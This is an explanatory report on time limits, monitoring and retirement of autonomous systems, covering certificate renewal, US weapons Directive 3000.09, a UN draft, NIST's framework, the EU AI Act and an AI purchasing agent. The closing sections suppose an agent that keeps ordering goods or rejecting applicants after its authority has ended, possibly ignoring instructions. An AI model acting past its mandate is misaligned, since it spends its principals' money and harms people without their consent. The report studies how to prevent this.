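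A file lease that expires while it is still needed causes little disruption, because the workstation contacts the server and continues. An expired certificate is riskier because it can cut off thousands of people at once, and someone may have to find out which certificate caused the failure before they can replace it.

### Renewal that checks nothing

Automation prevents forgotten renewals, but it can also keep a permission in force after its purpose has ended. Gray and Cheriton noted in 1989 that if workstations renew their leases early to save time, an idle workstation goes on renewing leases for files that nobody is using.

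Ma and colleagues describe a similar problem with certificates. Someone planning to sell a domain would probably not renew its certificate by hand, but a forgotten script will, leaving the seller with a fresh certificate just before the sale. They call automation a "double-edged sword" because it is also the only proven way to make short lifetimes practical.

The benefit of renewal depends on whether it repeats the check that could fail. Under the old rules, an authority could rely on a domain check for up to 398 days. Had that rule remained, an authority could have issued a 47-day certificate on the last of those days, and it could have stayed valid until 445 days after the check. The forum therefore also voted to reduce the reuse period in stages to 10 days, which lowers that maximum to 57 days. HARICA saw no significant security benefit in the shorter reuse period, but without it much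 of the benefit of shorter certificates could be lost. Several browser makers already regarded the reuse of old checks as a substantial risk, according to an earlier proposal (CA/Browser Forum, 2019).

Even a fresh domain check misses some changes. Ferry and colleagues linked one leaked private key to 4,614 certificates over three years. Log entries can count the same certificate twice, so there may have been fewer renewals, but the owner evidently kept the same key throughout. Each renewal could confirm who controlled the domain and still extend the life of a key that strangers could download. In the formula, the share of changes missed was 100%, so shortening the interval would not have helped. The same would be true of an AI agent whose access key renews itself whenever the agent is running.

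### When stopping is dangerous

The formula also assumes that ending a permission does no harm, which is wrong when a protection depends on that permission. The certificates that Windows computers use to verify Microsoft's update servers expire on 17 May or 19 June 2027, depending on the version. Pogorelec (2026), in *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027*, reports that computers without replacement certificates will lose access to Windows Update. They will keep running but get no new security fixes from that service.

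Most supported computers that install their monthly updates should receive the replacement certificates automatically, in some cases more than a year in advance. Administrators can also restore access after the deadline by installing the required update by hand. A neglected computer is more likely than a maintained one to miss both the automatic replacement and the manual repair, and it may already have lacked security fixes when its certificate expired.

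## Rules for time limits, monitoring and retirement of autonomous systems

File leases and web certificates have built-in time limits, but official rules for weapons and AI systems rarely require them. Most of these rules require people to monitor a system and be able to switch it off, which only helps if someone notices that it should stop.

### Time limits in US weapons policy

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected.

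The directive requires designers to build these weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. If an enemy has jammed the radio link, the weapon can't receive that input, so it must end the engagement.

A rule like this is useful because some weapons can operate where operators cannot recall them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, an attack drone that Russia deployed in February 2025. It can fly without a radio link and can reportedly choose its own targets.

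However, the limit applies to each engagement, not to the whole deployment. An automatic gun that guards a base for two years and fires for ten seconds at a time could finish every engagement on time, and nothing in the directive would set a date for the guard duty to end. The directive also gives no maximum number of hours or days, unlike the 1996 mines protocol, which has limits of 30 and 120 days.

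Time and area limits can also fail when circumstances change quickly. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The drones are still within their time and area limits, but the formation the commander chose no longer exists. The directive leaves it unclear whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks.

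The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, and it requires designers to minimise the chance of one. A weapon that correctly identified an enemy soldier but fired the day after a ceasefire would presumably count, even if every part had worked. The directive goes further than most safety rules here, because it comes close to treating behaviour that no longer fits its context as a failure.

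But the directive doesn't apply to mines, unexploded ordnance, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or anything that isn't a weapon system. It therefore excludes the military systems most like the main cases described earlier, including landmines and worms such as PlugX.

### Monitoring and approval

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Weapons that defend bases or vehicles against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision don't need this approval, but they must still meet the time and area requirement.

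Before a weapon enters use, the officials must check that someone is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, its input data and how people use it. The drift-detection methods used for hospital and credit models could help monitor the input data. If the surroundings change, the armed service responsible must decide whether the weapon needs more testing. The directive doesn't require the service to suspend the weapon in the meantime.

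An approval also has no expiry date. Someone who substantially changes a weapon's software, mission, targets or intended surroundings needs a new approval, but an unmodified weapon doesn't need another one just because ten years have passed. This rule might have helped with the Ariane project's reference units, which the project moved to a new rocket with a different trajectory, but it would not have helped with a mine left in the same field after the war ended.

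The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The weapon must still be designed with time and area limits, but the senior officials no longer have to check them.

### A revision due in September 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 version apparently still applies.

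The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company in February and March after it refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

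The government has a good reason for this requirement, since a supplier that could switch off a system during a battle would put soldiers at risk. But the requirement also removes one way of stopping a system that its military owner has neglected. It probably also rules out a licence that shuts the software down when the supplier's contract ends, unless the government has agreed to that.

Under the memorandum, agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. They can make exceptions, but each can last no more than a year. The memorandum sets no comparable limit on how long an AI system may stay in use without a new approval.

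### Does the Pentagon follow its own rules?

Public evidence on compliance is thin. An October report by GAO, the congressional auditor, found that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's guidelines (as described in Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The office that has overseen responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

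These findings are relevant because Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to follow the department's principles for responsible AI. They don't show that any weapon has exceeded its time limit. The Pentagon also hasn't said publicly whether it has deployed any fully autonomous offensive weapons, so outsiders can't check how it applies the directive to such weapons.

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and military systems and present commanders with options. The directive may not cover these agents, because software that only gives advice is arguably not a weapon system.

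*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions that AI agents undermine. One is that test results stay valid until somebody changes the system. An agent that stores memories may behave differently a week after testing, even if nobody has updated it.

One proposal is that where testing can't settle a question, the military should set conditions under which its evidence expires and name a person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The decision to use an agent would then need renewal, unlike an approval under Directive 3000.09. The proposal is based on a review of methods, and nobody has shown that it catches outdated agents in practice.

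### Limits proposed at the United Nations

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty to which the 1996 mines protocol belongs. An expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026), includes several measures that would limit how long such weapons can act:

- Countries would restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own.
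- A weapon could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, including through learning during use.
- People would have to be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it would need a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

The "and/or" means a country could satisfy that provision with an off switch alone, which would be no use if the operators lost contact with the weapon or forgot about it. The limit on duration could cover those cases, but the draft gives no figure for it and no maximum failure rate.

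An earlier report by the group had already concluded that countries should limit the duration and scope of these weapons' operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The main dispute is over whether to make such limits binding.

A review conference in Geneva took up that question from 16 to 21 November 2026. The convention's 128 members agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The conference president said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The result doesn't commit anyone to a binding treaty, and any agreement is unlikely before 2028.

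A large majority of countries appear to want binding rules. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 supporters and about a dozen opponents, including the United States, Israel and Russia. The total must include countries outside the convention, which has only 128 members. The campaign gave a lower figure at the conference's midpoint, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

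Supporters of restrictions on autonomous weapons argue that armies already use the technology and that delay puts civilians at risk. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects humans can't adequately understand, predict or control. A weapon left active with no end date would be hard to reconcile with the second ban, because nobody can predict who will be near it in ten years.

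Opponents of a new treaty don't necessarily reject limits on use. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate told the expert group that the draft's references to human control create no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law. The delegate also said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding agreement.

Existing law requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, including when they use autonomous weapons. But it sets no date or duration after which an autonomous weapon must switch itself off. A numerical limit, like those in the mines protocol, would give designers a requirement to build to that inspectors could test.

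The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did with the Mine Ban Treaty. The new treaty would bind its members, but the countries that make the most advanced weapons probably wouldn't join, just as the United States and Russia never joined the mine ban.

### NIST's voluntary framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is a list of outcomes that organisations can adopt voluntarily, and several deal with the end of a system's life:

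- The organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems.
- It monitors how they behave in use and plans how often to review its risk management.
- It assigns people to replace, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use.
- It has a procedure for decommissioning systems safely.

A rule that refers to a system's intended use could cover an outdated objective as well as a malfunction, depending on how the organisation recorded that use. If a hospital records a model's purpose as "predict admissions for the winter 2026 staffing plan", a reviewer can see in spring that the purpose has ended. Recording only "predict admissions" sets no end point.

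The NIST framework sets no universal review interval and doesn't require systems to stop when a review is overdue, though an organisation could add both requirements. NIST doesn't enforce the framework, and adopting it on paper doesn't show that a company has ever retired a system.

NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. That month, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agents' identity and authority. NIST sought comments on whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a particular task, how organisations should issue and revoke an agent's keys, and how the agent can prove that it is acting for a particular person.

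Task-based identities would expire by default when the task ended, but someone would still have to define when that was. The paper contains questions for a possible demonstration project, not requirements.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its main monitoring duties cover only "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act divides these duties between the *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

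A provider must collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout the system's lifetime. If the provider has reason to think the system no longer complies with the law, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. It must also design the system so that a person can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign trained people to oversee it. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which would help investigators find out what a neglected system had been doing.

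The provider's instructions must state the system's expected lifetime, but the law doesn't require the system to switch itself off when that lifetime ends. A deployer could forget the date and keep using the system.

Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. An amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. There is therefore no record of compliance yet.

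Systems already on the market when the duties start are also generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must eventually comply anyway. A company could therefore keep using an old hiring model outside these rules for years if nobody redesigned it. The exemption saves companies the cost of reworking existing products, but an old model that nobody has changed is likely to have drifted.

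### A purchasing agent after its contract ends

The table compares the texts. "Stops by itself" means that the system stops even if nobody notices a problem.

| Text | Who must act | Trigger | Stops by itself? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapon designers and commanders | An engagement can't stay within its intended time or area | Yes, unless an operator provides further input | Yes, within the US Defense Department |
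| UN draft of December 2025 | Governments | Limits on duration, area or number of attacks | Depends on how each country applies it | No |
| NIST risk framework | Organisations that adopt it | Results inconsistent with intended use, or planned retirement | No | No |
| NIST agent identity paper | Nobody yet | None set | Only if organisations choose expiring identities | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Breach of the law, or risk to health, safety or rights | No | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

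Suppose an EU company's AI agent orders €2,000 of laboratory gloves every week under a one-year contract. The contract ends on 30 June and the laboratory switches to another supplier, but nobody tells the agent to stop, and the old supplier's website still accepts its orders.

The EU AI Act's monitoring duties would not stop an agent that kept buying gloves nobody wanted. Buying gloves is not a high-risk use, and even if it were, a surplus of gloves doesn't endanger anyone's health or rights. The result could be different for an agent that kept rejecting job applicants by criteria the employer had abandoned. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the employer might have to suspend the agent, but only once someone had reason to suspect a problem.

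The company could have caught the purchasing agent if it had adopted NIST's framework and followed it carefully. The inventory would list the agent, and a reviewer who compared its recorded purpose with the expired contract would see that it should stop. If the company held reviews only at the end of each December, the agent would first place about 26 unwanted orders, costing €52,000. With quarterly reviews, a reviewer could catch the agent at the end of June, on the day the contract ended. If the reviewer missed it then, the agent would place another 13 orders, costing €26,000, before the September review.

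The weapons rules don't apply to a purchasing agent, but the company could adopt a similar approach. It would have to apply the time limit to the whole assignment, so that the agent had to stop on 30 June or ask a person before ordering again. If each order counted as a separate engagement, the agent would never reach the limit, because every order would finish within minutes. The company could also cap the number of orders at 52, much as the UN draft limits the number of attacks.

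The most reliable time limit would be an access key that the supplier's website stops accepting after 30 June, because it would work even if the agent ignored its instructions. If the company renewed the contract but forgot to extend the key, the laboratory would miss a delivery. To avoid this, the company could make whoever signs the new contract responsible for extending the key.
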